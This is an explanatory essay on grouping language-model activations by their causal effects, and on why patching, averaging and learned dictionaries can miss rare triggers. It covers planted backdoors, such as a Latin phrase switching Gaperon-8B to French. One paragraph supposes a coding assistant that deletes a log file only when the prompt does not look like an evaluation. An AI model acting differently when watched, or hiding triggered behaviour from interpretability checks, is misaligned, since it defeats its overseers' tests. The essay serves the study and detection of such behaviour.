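# Activations that have the same effect on ordinary inputs but different effects under rare triggers

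## Grouping activations by what they cause

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A large network spreads that computation over millions of numbers, too many for a person to follow, so researchers sort the network's internal states into a manageable number of groups. One way is to group states by their effects, so that two states count as the same if swapping one for the other doesn't change what the network does afterward. This idea is older than today's language models and came from work on causation in general, in which researchers sorted images, climate data and recordings of neurons. Much current work on language models relies on it.

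### Activations, and how to change one

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position (the residual stream). The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. Gaperon-8B, a model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026), has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per position, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces about thirteen million numbers. Those at the last position determine the next token. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last can use information from the whole prompt.

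Here, "state" means the activation, or part of an activation, under study. "Context" means everything else that helps determine the output once the state is fixed, including activations at other positions, later tokens, and the rest of the prompt. "Target" means the downstream quantity in which a researcher measures effects, usually the next-token probabilities.

An intervention sets a state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a tiny network that takes two truth values, written as 0 and 1. On the input (0, 1), its two hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which means False because it is negative. Changing the first hidden number to 1.34 while keeping the input the same raises the output to 0.48, which means True.

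With language models the usual intervention is activation patching. Suppose a prompt makes a model continue in French, and the same prompt with a few words garbled makes it continue in English. The researcher runs the intact prompt and stores its activations, runs the garbled prompt and notes the output, then runs the garbled prompt again with one stored activation copied into its old place. If the French comes back, that activation carried what mattered. Kulumba and colleagues score the outcome as

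recovery = 100% × (D_patched − D_garbled) / (D_intact − D_garbled)

where D is the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. Ablation runs in the other direction: start from the intact run, overwrite one activation with its garbled counterpart or with zeros, and see whether the French disappears. Patching tests whether an activation is enough to bring a behaviour back, ablation whether the behaviour can do without it.

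Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains that researchers commonly build the vector from the difference between activations under contrasting conditions, such as cheerful and gloomy text. Patching a whole activation copies in a value that some real input produced. Steering may create a value that no input would produce, so the two methods can give different impressions of what a state does.

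### Why anyone wants fewer variables

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that weights, activation functions and vectors of numbers already account for everything a network does, but that this account doesn't help a person understand it. They compare networks to the weather or an economy, which are also systems of very many small, densely connected variables. People make sense of such systems using macro-variables, a few large quantities that stand in for the many small ones. For example, El Niño is a macro-variable over wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific.

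A summary makes a poor macro-variable if it groups together states that have different effects. Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* illustrates this with an example from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL. If one kind raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it, then raising total cholesterol by ten points has no definite effect, because the effect depends on which kind increased. If both kinds had the same effect on the heart, the sum would be a good macro-variable. Eberhardt's rule is to merge states with the same causal effect and to stop merging where a manipulation would become ambiguous.

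A grouping can also be too fine. Geiger and colleagues repeat the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say the bird pecked because the target was crimson. The bird would have pecked just as readily at scarlet, so for this bird the two colors belong in the same group.

### The causal partition

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, turned this way of thinking into a definition. Their setting is vision. An image I consists of pixels, the micro-variables, and some perceiving system (a person, an animal, a single neuron) responds with a behaviour T that either occurs or does not. They write man(I = i) for the operation of changing the pixels to those of image i while leaving everything else alone, including whatever hidden factors produced the original image. Two images i and j then belong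 to the same causal class if and only if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

The causal partition is the division of all images into these classes. The visual cause of T is defined as the variable whose value is the image's class. A researcher who knows the classes and has measured the effect of one image from each can infer the effects of all the others without further experiments.

A visual cause is made up of pixels, as a table is made up of atoms, rather than being a separate link between the pixels and the behaviour. Nobody can change it without changing some pixels. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016), a later paper by the same three researchers, extends the definition to effects that are themselves made of many small measurements, such as the activity of a hundred neurons. It describes the causal partition as the coarsest description that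 keeps all the causal information.

The observational partition groups images by P(T | I = i) instead, that is, by what an onlooker should expect after merely seeing image i. It is what an ordinary classifier learns, and it can be an excellent guide to prediction while being wrong about causes. A barometer predicts the weather, but turning its needle by hand does not bring out the sun. Chalupka and colleagues make the difference visible with a toy world run by two hidden fair coins. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar; if the second does, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also, separately, when the first coin landed heads. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour. Only the horizontal one causes it, because painting a vertical bar into the picture does nothing to the coin. Eberhardt gives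 numbers for such a world, stated as the probability that the behaviour does not occur (T = 0):

| Image contains | P(T = 0) after seeing it | P(T = 0) after putting it there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no bar | 1 | 0.83 |
| vertical bar only | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| both bars | 0 | 0.17 |

The middle column has four different values, so the observational partition has four cells. The last column has two values, so the causal partition has two cells, which differ only in whether there is a horizontal bar. The 0.83 is the midpoint between 1 and 0.66, because the first coin still lands heads half the time no matter what someone paints. Here the causal partition only merges cells of the observational one. According to Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem, this happens in almost all cases.

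Their theory has a precursor in computational mechanics, a branch of complex systems research. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield consider a process that emits a sequence of symbols. They put two histories in the same causal state if and only if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. For example, suppose a lamp never flashes two seconds in a row and otherwise flashes with probability one half. The probabilities of its future flashes depend only on whether it flashed in the last second, so the process has two causal states.

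Shalizi and Crutchfield also describe a procedure for building the partition in steps. It first groups histories that give the same distribution over the next symbol, then splits those groups according to the next two symbols, the next three, and so on. Histories that look identical one step ahead may differ at the fifth step, so the resulting partition depends on how far ahead the researcher compares them.

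"Causal" is weaker here than it sounds. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in the philosopher David Hume's sense, in which a cause is whatever its effect regularly follows. Their definition involves no interventions, so in the vocabulary of the bars example, causal states form an observational partition of histories. Chalupka and colleagues added experimental interventions.

### From images to networks

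The definition carries over to a neural network, with an activation in place of the image and the model's output in place of the behaviour. Two activations are effect-equivalent over a stated set of contexts if, in each of those contexts, setting one by intervention gives the same output as setting the other. An effect-based partition divides activation space into groups of effect-equivalent activations, called cells.

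In a network, the context plays the role of the hidden coin. When a model runs normally, the state at one position and the activations at all the others come from the same prompt, so they are correlated, much as the vertical bar is with the first coin. A state may therefore predict the output without causing it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a network's activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. Intervening on the state breaks the correlation, and this is far easier here than in climate science or neurology because a researcher can read and overwrite any number in a network exactly.

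Causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and his co-authors have developed over several papers, adds a hypothesis about what the cells mean. The researcher writes down a small algorithm with a few named variables and matches each variable to a location in the network. If changing a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same answer as changing the matching state in the network, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, meaning a simplification that remains true under intervention.

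The test is the interchange intervention, which patches activations and compares the result with a prediction. Geiger and colleagues explain it with an imaginary network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits, stores their sum at some location L, and then adds the third.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and store the activation at L. According to the hypothesis, this activation stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
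3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, with the stored activation copied into L.

The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If L held only the first digit, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the hypothesis would fail. Three digits give a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. If every pair comes out as predicted, the activations at L fall into 19 cells, one for each sum of the first two digits from 0 to 18. The activations from (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) may look quite different as lists of numbers, and may even carry traces of the third digit, but they have the same effect on the output.

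Geiger and colleagues (2025) break any abstraction of this sort into three operations, which are dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. They show all three on a hand-built network that looks at two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both fail to match. Four neurons together represent whether the first pair matches, and four more represent whether the second pair matches. The remaining hidden neurons are dropped, and the real-valued activity in each group of four is reduced to True or False. Merging values produces the cells, so this is the step where two states with different effects could get the same label. Trained networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the network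 and the algorithm agree.

The procedure works on real language models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes two months after April, and found an eight-dimensional part of the activation that carries the starting month. Replacing that part with its counterpart from a question about six months after October should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. Swaps like this, made just before the point in layer 18 where the model combines the month with the number, gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time.

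### States that agree until they do not

In the same experiments, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers questions about months by doing ordinary addition and then converting the sum to a month. To find six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The states for sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a researcher who tested only questions about months would have good reason to put them in one cell. But when Feucht and colleagues copied states like these into plain addition prompts, the model gave different numbers for them every time.

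A merge is the placing of two activations in one cell even though they have different effects in some context, which is called a separating context. In the addition example, the separating context was easy to find because anyone who suspects that a model is adding will try an addition prompt. It is harder to find when it almost never occurs. A researcher might put two activations in one cell because they lead to the same output in every test. Then a rare phrase appears in the prompt, and one of them leads to a different output. Did the researcher make a mistake in grouping them, and could any reasonable amount of testing have revealed it?

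This can happen in at least three ways. The simplest is a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a particular input triggers it. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless one, in which three Latin words (nine tokens in total) switch the model's output from English to French with a 98.9% success rate. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that early layers assemble each word separately and that the switch needs all three. If so, the activations produced by the first word should have much the same effect on the choice of language as those produced by an unrelated Latin word, until the other two words appear.

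A model can also have a capability that doesn't show in its answers. Llama often gets questions with large numbers wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved the state from wrongly answered month questions into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (30 for the October question) in 63% of interventions. In those cases it had done the addition but failed to turn the sum into a month. Grouping these states by the months they produce could easily put them with states in which the sum itself was wrong.

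Finally, behaviour may depend on the model's situation. For example, a coding assistant might leave a log file alone when its prompt looks like an evaluation and delete it when the prompt looks like ordinary use. Its activations may well differ according to what it would do outside an evaluation. But if all of a researcher's contexts look like evaluations, the assistant will leave the file alone whichever of those activations the researcher patches in.

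## What "same effect" is relative to

Two activations may have the same effect during an evaluation and different effects outside one, so whether their effects are the same depends on which contexts count. It also depends on how a researcher combines results from different contexts, a choice that is easier to overlook. The usual method, averaging, can hide a difference that appeared in every test.

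### State, context and output

Let g(s, c) be the value of the target when a researcher sets the state to s in context c and lets the rest of the computation run. For the coding assistant, s is an activation, c is everything else in the prompt, and g(s, c) is the probability that the assistant deletes the log file. One patching experiment measures g for one state in one context. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses "context" in nearly the same sense, to mean one setting of all the variables that come from outside a causal model. Given a context and an intervention, the model's equations determine everything else.

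A model small enough to check by hand has a state of two bits, m and k, and a context of one trigger bit t, which equals 1 with probability p. The model outputs m when the trigger is absent (t = 0) and m XOR k when it is present (t = 1), where m XOR k is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. So m is the model's default answer, and setting k = 1 works like a planted instruction to reverse that answer when the trigger appears.

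| State (m, k) | Output if t = 0 | Output if t = 1 | Average output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | p |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |

### Every context, almost every context, or the average

On the strictest reading, "same effect" means effect-equivalence over a set of contexts C. In symbols,

s ~ s′ if and only if g(s, c) = g(s′, c) for every c in C.

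If C contains only t = 0, the toy model has two cells, one for m = 0 and one for m = 1, and k makes no difference. If C contains both values of t, no two rows of the table agree in both output columns, so there are four cells. The cells don't depend on the probability p, so a rare trigger separates (0, 0) from (0, 1) just as well as a common one.

A looser reading requires the same output only in almost every context, so contexts need probabilities. Let D(s, s′) be the probability that a randomly drawn context gives s and s′ different outputs. In mathematics, "almost every" usually means D = 0, which gives the strict partition again in the toy model for any p strictly between 0 and 1. People working with real networks are more likely to accept a small D. At p = 0.00001, the states (0, 0) and (0, 1) have D = 0.00001, so a tolerance of 0.001 merges them and leaves two cells.

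A tolerance doesn't define cells on its own. Suppose there are 101 states, numbered 0 to 100, and 100 equally likely contexts. State n outputs 1 in the first n contexts and 0 in the rest. Neighbouring states differ in one context, so a 1% tolerance puts each state in the same cell as the next. State 0 therefore ends up in the same cell as state 100, although the two differ in every context. Avoiding this requires a further rule, such as comparing every state with a fixed representative of its cell.

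The third reading compares averages. Let

A(s) = Σ P(c) g(s, c), summed over all contexts c,

and count two states as the same if A(s) = A(s′). At p = 0.00001 the four states of the toy model have averages of 0, 0.00001, 1 and 0.99999. Strictly speaking that still makes four cells, but only a difference of 0.00001 keeps (0, 0) apart from (0, 1), and anyone estimating these averages from experiments will probably miss it.

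At p = 1/2 the averages are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the states (0, 1) and (1, 1) fall into one cell even though they disagree in every context. Without the trigger, (0, 1) gives 0 and (1, 1) gives 1. With the trigger, (0, 1) gives 1 and (1, 1) gives 0. These two differences have opposite signs, so they cancel in the average. Rarity isn't the cause, since half of the contexts contain the trigger.

Agreement in every context implies agreement in almost every context, which in turn implies equal averages. Neither step works in reverse. For outputs between 0 and 1 there is a simple inequality,

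|A(s) − A(s′)| ≤ D(s, s′),

because contexts in which the two states agree contribute nothing to the gap between the averages, and each of the others contributes at most its own probability. A large gap between averages therefore proves that two states often differ. A small gap proves nothing.

Beckers and colleagues face the same choices when they define how far one causal model is from another. They offer three measures: the worst-case distance over all contexts, the expected distance, and the probability that the distance is at least β. These measures also apply to pairs of states. Each compares outputs within each context before combining contexts, which prevents the cancellation. At p = 1/2, the expected distance between (0, 1) and (1, 1) is 1, the largest possible value, while the distance between their average outputs is 0.

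Geiger and colleagues' approximate version of causal abstraction explicitly weights interventions by a probability distribution, which they contrast with taking the maximum distance. The choice can change the verdict a good deal. Suppose the hypothesis is that the toy model stores m and simply outputs it, and suppose half of the states have k = 1. The share of interchange interventions that come out as predicted is then 1 − p/2. For the same model, this is 99.9995% at p = 0.00001, 75% at p = 1/2, and 50% if the trigger is always present. Under the maximum distance, the hypothesis fails if the trigger is possible at all.

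### The original definition takes an average

The definition that started this line of work uses averages. The causal classes of Chalupka and colleagues rest on P(T | man(I = i)), which they spell out as

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | I = i, H = h) P(H = h), summed over h.

H stands for hidden variables that influence both the image and the behaviour, such as the first coin in the world of bars. In the notation used here, the image is the state, h is the context, and P(T | I = i, H = h) is g(i, h). The formula multiplies g(i, h) by the probability of each context h and sums over the contexts. Their later definition for systems whose effects have many parts contains the same sum.

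The 0.83 for images without a horizontal bar is a sum of this kind, with equal weight on 1 (the first coin lands tails) and 0.66 (it lands heads). Averaging hides no differences between images here, because the behaviour depends only on the horizontal bar and the coin, so images with equal averages also have equal values on tails and on heads. But an image that gave 0.66 on tails and 1 on heads would also average 0.83, so it would be in the same class as the blank image even though the two differ whichever way the coin lands.

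An experimenter who cannot see the context that changes an intervention's effect has little choice but to average over contexts. Researchers studying a neural network don't have to average, because they wrote the prompt and can see the context. The habit of averaging comes from sciences in which the context was hidden.

### Why adding contexts can only split cells

The strict reading has a property that makes it easy to reason about. Call it the refinement lemma.

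*Lemma.* If a set of contexts C′ contains another set C, then every cell of the partition based on C′ lies inside a single cell of the partition based on C.

*Proof.* Two states in the same cell of the C′ partition give the same output in every context in C′. Every context in C is also in C′, so the two states give the same output in every context in C and therefore share a cell of the C partition.

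Adding the trigger context to the toy model splits the two cells into four, and adding more contexts can't merge them again. One context is therefore enough to show that two activations differ, but activations grouped together might still be separated until every context has been checked. The same is true of more detailed targets, because two states that give the same probabilities for the next five tokens also give the same probabilities for the next one. Shalizi and Crutchfield rely on this when they compare longer and longer futures step by step.

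A version of the lemma applies to changes in an activation, as well as to pairs of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study the "behavioral null-space" of a network. If ψ is the computation from some layer onward and X is a set of activations, the null-space is

N(ψ, X) = all vectors v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

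Adding such a vector changes the activation but not the output. Grant and colleagues treat such shifts as harmless to claims about the overall computation, though they may be harmful to claims about individual steps within it. Since v has to pass the test for every x in X, enlarging X can only remove vectors from the null-space, so whether a shift is harmless depends on X. Grant and colleagues call a behavioural change dormant when it has an effect in some contexts but not in others, which is how k behaves in the toy model.

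The lemma does not hold for averages. If t = 0 is the only context, (0, 1) and (1, 1) have averages of 0 and 1, so they are in different cells. Adding t = 1 with equal weight makes both averages 0.5, which puts the two states in the same cell. It also separates (0, 0) from (0, 1), which used to share a cell. The new partition is therefore neither finer nor coarser than the old one, and a researcher who compares averages can lose a distinction by running more tests.

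The tolerant reading fails in a more ordinary way. Suppose two states differ in one of the ten contexts a researcher has tried. At a tolerance of 1%, they belong in separate cells. If the researcher adds 990 contexts in which the states agree, they differ in only one context in a thousand and belong in the same cell. Adding a long list of everyday prompts to a short list of suspicious ones has this effect.

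The lemma compares a set of contexts with a larger one and leaves open which set to use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) makes that choice part of a general definition meant to cover most existing notions of causal abstraction. Under this definition, a high-level model abstracts a low-level one with respect to a chosen set of queries, such as interventions on certain variables, and the two models must yield consistent answers to those queries. Adding queries adds conditions to satisfy.

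"Every intervention" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original form of constructive abstraction requires agreement under every intervention compatible with the high-level model, including ones that set activations to values no input produces. The paper uses a weaker, "input-restricted" version, in which all the swapped-in values come from running the network on real inputs. Two networks that do equally well under the weaker version could still differ considerably under the stronger one.

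### How a merge comes about

The simplest reason two activations get merged is that nobody tested a context in which their effects differ. A researcher who tests the toy model only with t = 0 finds that changing k has no effect, which is correct for those contexts. The data contain no trace of the trigger, so no reanalysis can reveal it, and the researcher has to test new contexts.

A researcher can also test the separating context and then lose the result by averaging. Suppose the researcher tests the state (0, 1) a million times at p = 0.00001. About ten tests will include the trigger, and the output will be 1 in all of them. The average will be near 0.00001, which looks like noise. But the data already contain the difference, and sorting the results by context would show that the output reversed in every triggered test.

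The procedures for learning causal partitions involve this sort of smoothing. Chalupka and colleagues (2016) estimate the effect of each state, cluster the estimates, and merge clusters whose estimated effects differ by less than a threshold. They need the threshold because estimates from a finite sample never match exactly, but a threshold large enough to allow for sampling noise will also merge clusters whose true effects differ by 0.00001.

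There are good reasons to allow some tolerance even with perfect data. In an invented example from *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, by Kinney and Watson (2020), making someone smoke Marlboros gives them a 2.6% chance of dying before 50, against 2.4% for other brands and 0.1% for not smoking. The chance of dying between 70 and 90 is 69.8% for Marlboro, 70.2% for other brands and 94.8% for non-smokers. Requiring exactly equal effects puts the brands in separate categories, and Kinney and Watson reasonably object that for most purposes there are only smokers and non-smokers. But the largest gap between the brands is 0.004, 400 times the gap between (0, 0) and (0, 1) at p = 0.00001, so any rule that merges the brands by the size of the gap will also erase k. A rule that also depended on what the gap consists of would do better, because the brands differ slightly in general,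 whereas the toy states differ completely in a few cases.

Kinney and Watson also note that one of the learning algorithms compares only the mean of the target for different causes. Two quite different distributions can have the same mean, so comparing means is a second way to miss a difference.

A third average runs over the states in a cell. Beckers and colleagues discuss an intervention such as setting a room to 70°F. One could in principle superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average is 70°F, but no heater works that way. They therefore assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention and take the expected effect. In the toy model, "set m to 1" could mean (1, 0) or (1, 1). If only one state in a thousand has k = 1, the average output for m = 1 is 0.999 even when the trigger is present in every test. If the trigger is also rare, with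 p = 0.00001, a random test has a one in a hundred million chance of showing the reversal. Beckers and colleagues remark that leaving out rare boundary cases is often the whole point of an abstraction, as when the ideal gas law describes only gases in equilibrium. Whether this also justifies leaving out a backdoor depends on what the partition is for.

### When the trigger is part of the state

So far the trigger has been separate from the activation, but in a language model it is often part of it, because the activation may already encode a trigger phrase from earlier in the prompt.

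Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost every setting of the weights in a standard language model with smooth components, two different prompts never give exactly the same activation at the last position. They also made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no matches. Someone can engineer an exception, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings, and rounding the numbers (quantization) can create one too. The usual random starting weights followed by ordinary training avoid exceptions with probability one. So adding a trigger to a prompt changes the last activation at least slightly, but the proof does not imply that the difference is large or that it changes the next token.

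To model this, move t into the state. There are now eight states (m, k, t) and no context, and each state has a single output. The true partition has two cells:

- output 0: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1)
- output 1: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1)

A researcher who collects states from ordinary prompts will see only the four with t = 0. In these four the cell always matches m, so a classifier trained on them will learn to assign cells by m. On the other four, it gets (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) right and (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) wrong. These errors come from assigning cells to states that nobody had measured, since the researcher tested each collected state completely and took no averages.

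That last step is a standard part of the method. Chalupka and colleagues finish their 2016 procedure by training a classifier on the clustered examples and using it to label every other possible input. They acknowledge that the procedure works perfectly only if effects vary smoothly across inputs, and a trigger is designed to change the effect abruptly. Their demonstration used 10,000 images, 2,500 from each of four kinds. They call this an ideal dataset that they could build only because they already knew which features mattered, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not know.

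Adding more contexts does not help here, because the test is missing a state. The researcher has to run the model on a prompt that contains the trigger or construct a suitable activation directly. Constructed activations can mislead, as Sutter and colleagues show with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing. They then define a direction in activation space halfway between that neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping values along this new direction makes "the woman next to the counter" take "are" where "the man" takes "is", as if gender controlled the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender that way. They call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in pretrained models, in grammatical agreement and in two-digit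 addition. An effect that appears only under constructed activations could therefore come from the intervention and never occur on any input.

### When the state is an entire layer

A researcher could try to eliminate contexts by using a larger state, such as the residual stream at every position of one layer. During a forward pass, the single run of the network that produces the next token, later layers have no other source of information about the prompt, so g(s, c) is just g(s). If two such states give the same next-token probabilities, no context within that pass can make their effects differ.

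Using the complete layer state removes the untested context but leaves the trigger as rare as before. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a layer's activations as a matrix with one row per token, and relies on the result of Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions which GPT-2 meets, each such matrix comes from exactly one input. A complete layer state thus amounts to a whole prompt in another form. For Gaperon-8B and a prompt of a hundred tokens, it has 409,600 numbers, and every new prompt gives a new state. The question is then which prompts the researcher ran, rather than which contexts the researcher tested, and the prompts with the trigger are still missing.

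A rare difference can also depend on later tokens rather than the context. Suppose that (m, k) is a complete layer state and that the trigger arrives with the user's next message. If the target is only the next token, there are two cells, because the model outputs m whatever k is. If the target includes the model's answers after every possible continuation, there are four, because k affects the answer when a continuation contains the trigger.

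When a researcher patches a complete layer state, the layers below it keep their activations from the original run at earlier positions. The network uses those activations to compute the activations for each new token, so they are part of the context too. Two complete layer states that look interchangeable for one token may therefore need testing with different lower-layer activations to see whether they are interchangeable over a longer conversation.

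### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

The Causal Coarsening Theorem of Chalupka and colleagues looks as if it might help. It covers all the probability distributions over images, hidden variables and behaviour that produce any given observational partition. For all of these distributions except a set of zero volume (Lebesgue measure zero), the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, meaning it may merge observational cells but does not split them.

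In their proof, Chalupka and colleagues describe a distribution by three sets of numbers: the probability of the behaviour given each image and each hidden setting h, the probability of each image given h, and the probability of h itself. The causal effect of an image depends only on the first and third sets. With those fixed, two images with different causal effects can share an observational cell only if the probabilities of the images given h satisfy a particular polynomial equation. Some choices of these probabilities violate the equation, and a polynomial equation that doesn't hold everywhere holds only on a set of zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have zero volume. This proves a slightly simpler version of the theorem, and the full proof repeats the argument with the observational partition held fixed.

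The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. If images that predict the same thing also cause the same thing, an experimenter can sort images into classes using observational data, intervene on one image from each class, and apply the result to the rest of that class. For a network, it is tempting to infer that activations which look alike in ordinary data will also act alike under a trigger.

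The theorem compares two partitions that come from one joint distribution, so the probabilities of the hidden settings are the same for both. If those probabilities change, for example because a previously absent trigger appears, the new distribution has its own observational and causal partitions. The theorem relates these new partitions to each other, but it implies nothing about how the old observational partition relates to the new causal one.

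In the toy model, let the trigger be independent of the state, so that seeing a state and setting it give the same probabilities. The theorem holds at p = 0, where both partitions have two cells, and at p = 0.00001, where both have four. But the partition at p = 0 merges states that are separate at p = 0.00001. At p = 1/2 both partitions have three cells and group (0, 1) with (1, 1), although these two states have different effects in every context. The theorem still holds because both partitions are based on averages.

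The shortcut that the theorem allows can even make things worse. With p = 0, a researcher who follows it needs one state with m = 0 and one with m = 1. If those are (0, 0) and (1, 0), the researcher labels the states with k = 1 without intervening on any of them.

"Almost all" here describes distributions, not how rare a context is. Kinney and Watson add that the result matters only to someone who accepts that volume in the space of distributions is a fair guide to which distributions turn up. That assumption is doubtful when someone has chosen a network's behaviour on purpose, as the developers of a backdoor do. The toy model makes a stronger point because it needs no exceptional distribution.

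## How learning methods choose the contexts they test

The table for the toy model has four rows of states and two columns of trigger values, so a researcher can fill in every cell. The same table for a language model would need a row for every activation and a column for every prompt that could surround it. Researchers fill in a tiny part of it and then combine the results. Methods for learning effect-based groups differ mainly in which cells they fill in.

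### Estimating effects, then clustering them

Causal feature learning, a family of procedures begun by Chalupka and colleagues, works along the rows because it clusters states by their average effects. The researcher chooses the states, such as a set of images, but the contexts are whatever hidden circumstances hold during the trials. Each context therefore appears about as often as it does in the setting where the researcher ran the trials. A rare trigger stays rare in the data, and its effect on the averages is too small to exceed the clustering threshold, as in the toy model.

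### Swapping activations between inputs

Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, starts from a hypothesis about what a network computes. A variable in the hypothesis, such as the sum of two digits, may be spread over many neurons that also carry other things, so the method looks for it among combinations of neurons. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the steps:

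1. Take two inputs from the task's dataset, a base and a source, and run the network on both.
2. Rotate the two activations at the chosen location, so that the same information is laid out along new axes.
3. Overwrite a few of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
4. Compare the output with the hypothesis's prediction, and adjust the rotation to make the two match more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

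The state is the group of coordinates that comes from the source. The context is everything that comes from the base, including the other coordinates of the same activation. The score is interchange intervention accuracy over all pairs.

Both inputs come from the same dataset. If a fraction p of the dataset contains a rare trigger and the pairs are random, the base contains the trigger in a fraction p of pairs, and both inputs contain it in p² of them. At p = 0.00001, both inputs contain it in one pair in ten billion. For a dataset built from templates, p is usually zero. The training in step 4 then does not favor a rotation that separates the toy states (0, 0) and (0, 1) over one that ignores k.

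Even if a dataset contains the trigger, filtering may remove it before the experiment starts. Li and colleagues keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, because otherwise a failure of the model could look like a failure of the interpretation. This is sensible for studying how a model does a task, but if a backdoor works by making the model answer wrongly, the filter removes the inputs on which the backdoor operates.

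### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Standard training compares the approximation with the original activation, so it rewards features that capture the activation's contents, whether or not they affect the output. End-to-end training instead puts the approximation back into the model and penalises any change in the next-token probabilities, so it rewards features for their effect on the output.

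End-to-end training uses ordinary training text as its contexts and puts each rewritten activation back into the prompt it came from, so it uses only one cell per row of the large table. Suppose the dictionary rewrites the activations x and x′, from the prompts c and c′, as the same vector. Training checks that this vector can replace x in c and x′ in c′, but it never tests x in c′, as an interchange intervention would. A dictionary that drops k from the toy model makes no errors until a trigger appears in the training text, and then adds at most p to the average error.

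Effect-based training can also fit its own test too closely. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, which works on the model's weights, with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation. They trained the transcoders both layer by layer and end-to-end. The end-to-end transcoders performed worse than their method when the evaluation procedure differed from the training procedure. The features of these transcoders also scored as less coherent when a language model judged whether the inputs that activate a feature belong together. Both results come from ordinary text, so changing the intervention procedure was enough to change the evaluation result without any unusual prompt.

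### Removing parts of the weights

That method is a form of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts and identifies the ones it needs on each input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. A small extra network estimates a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input. If g = 1, the model needs all of that subcomponent. If g = 0, a researcher should be able to remove any amount of it without changing the output.

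Training tests these estimates by multiplying every subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. One penalty applies whenever the output changes, and another applies to large values of g, so that the model appears to need as few subcomponents as possible. Since g depends on the input, this method can represent a part that matters in one context and is idle in another, which a single average per state cannot do. The 2025 experiments used toy models whose mechanisms were already known.

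Random removal can miss combinations of subcomponents that together have a large effect. For example, the importance estimates might wrongly mark 100 subcomponents as unneeded, where 50 each raise an output by 1 and the other 50 each lower it by 1, so their effects cancel. If a researcher keeps a random fraction of each one, the output typically changes by about 3. If the researcher removes only the 50 that lower the output, it rises by 50, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

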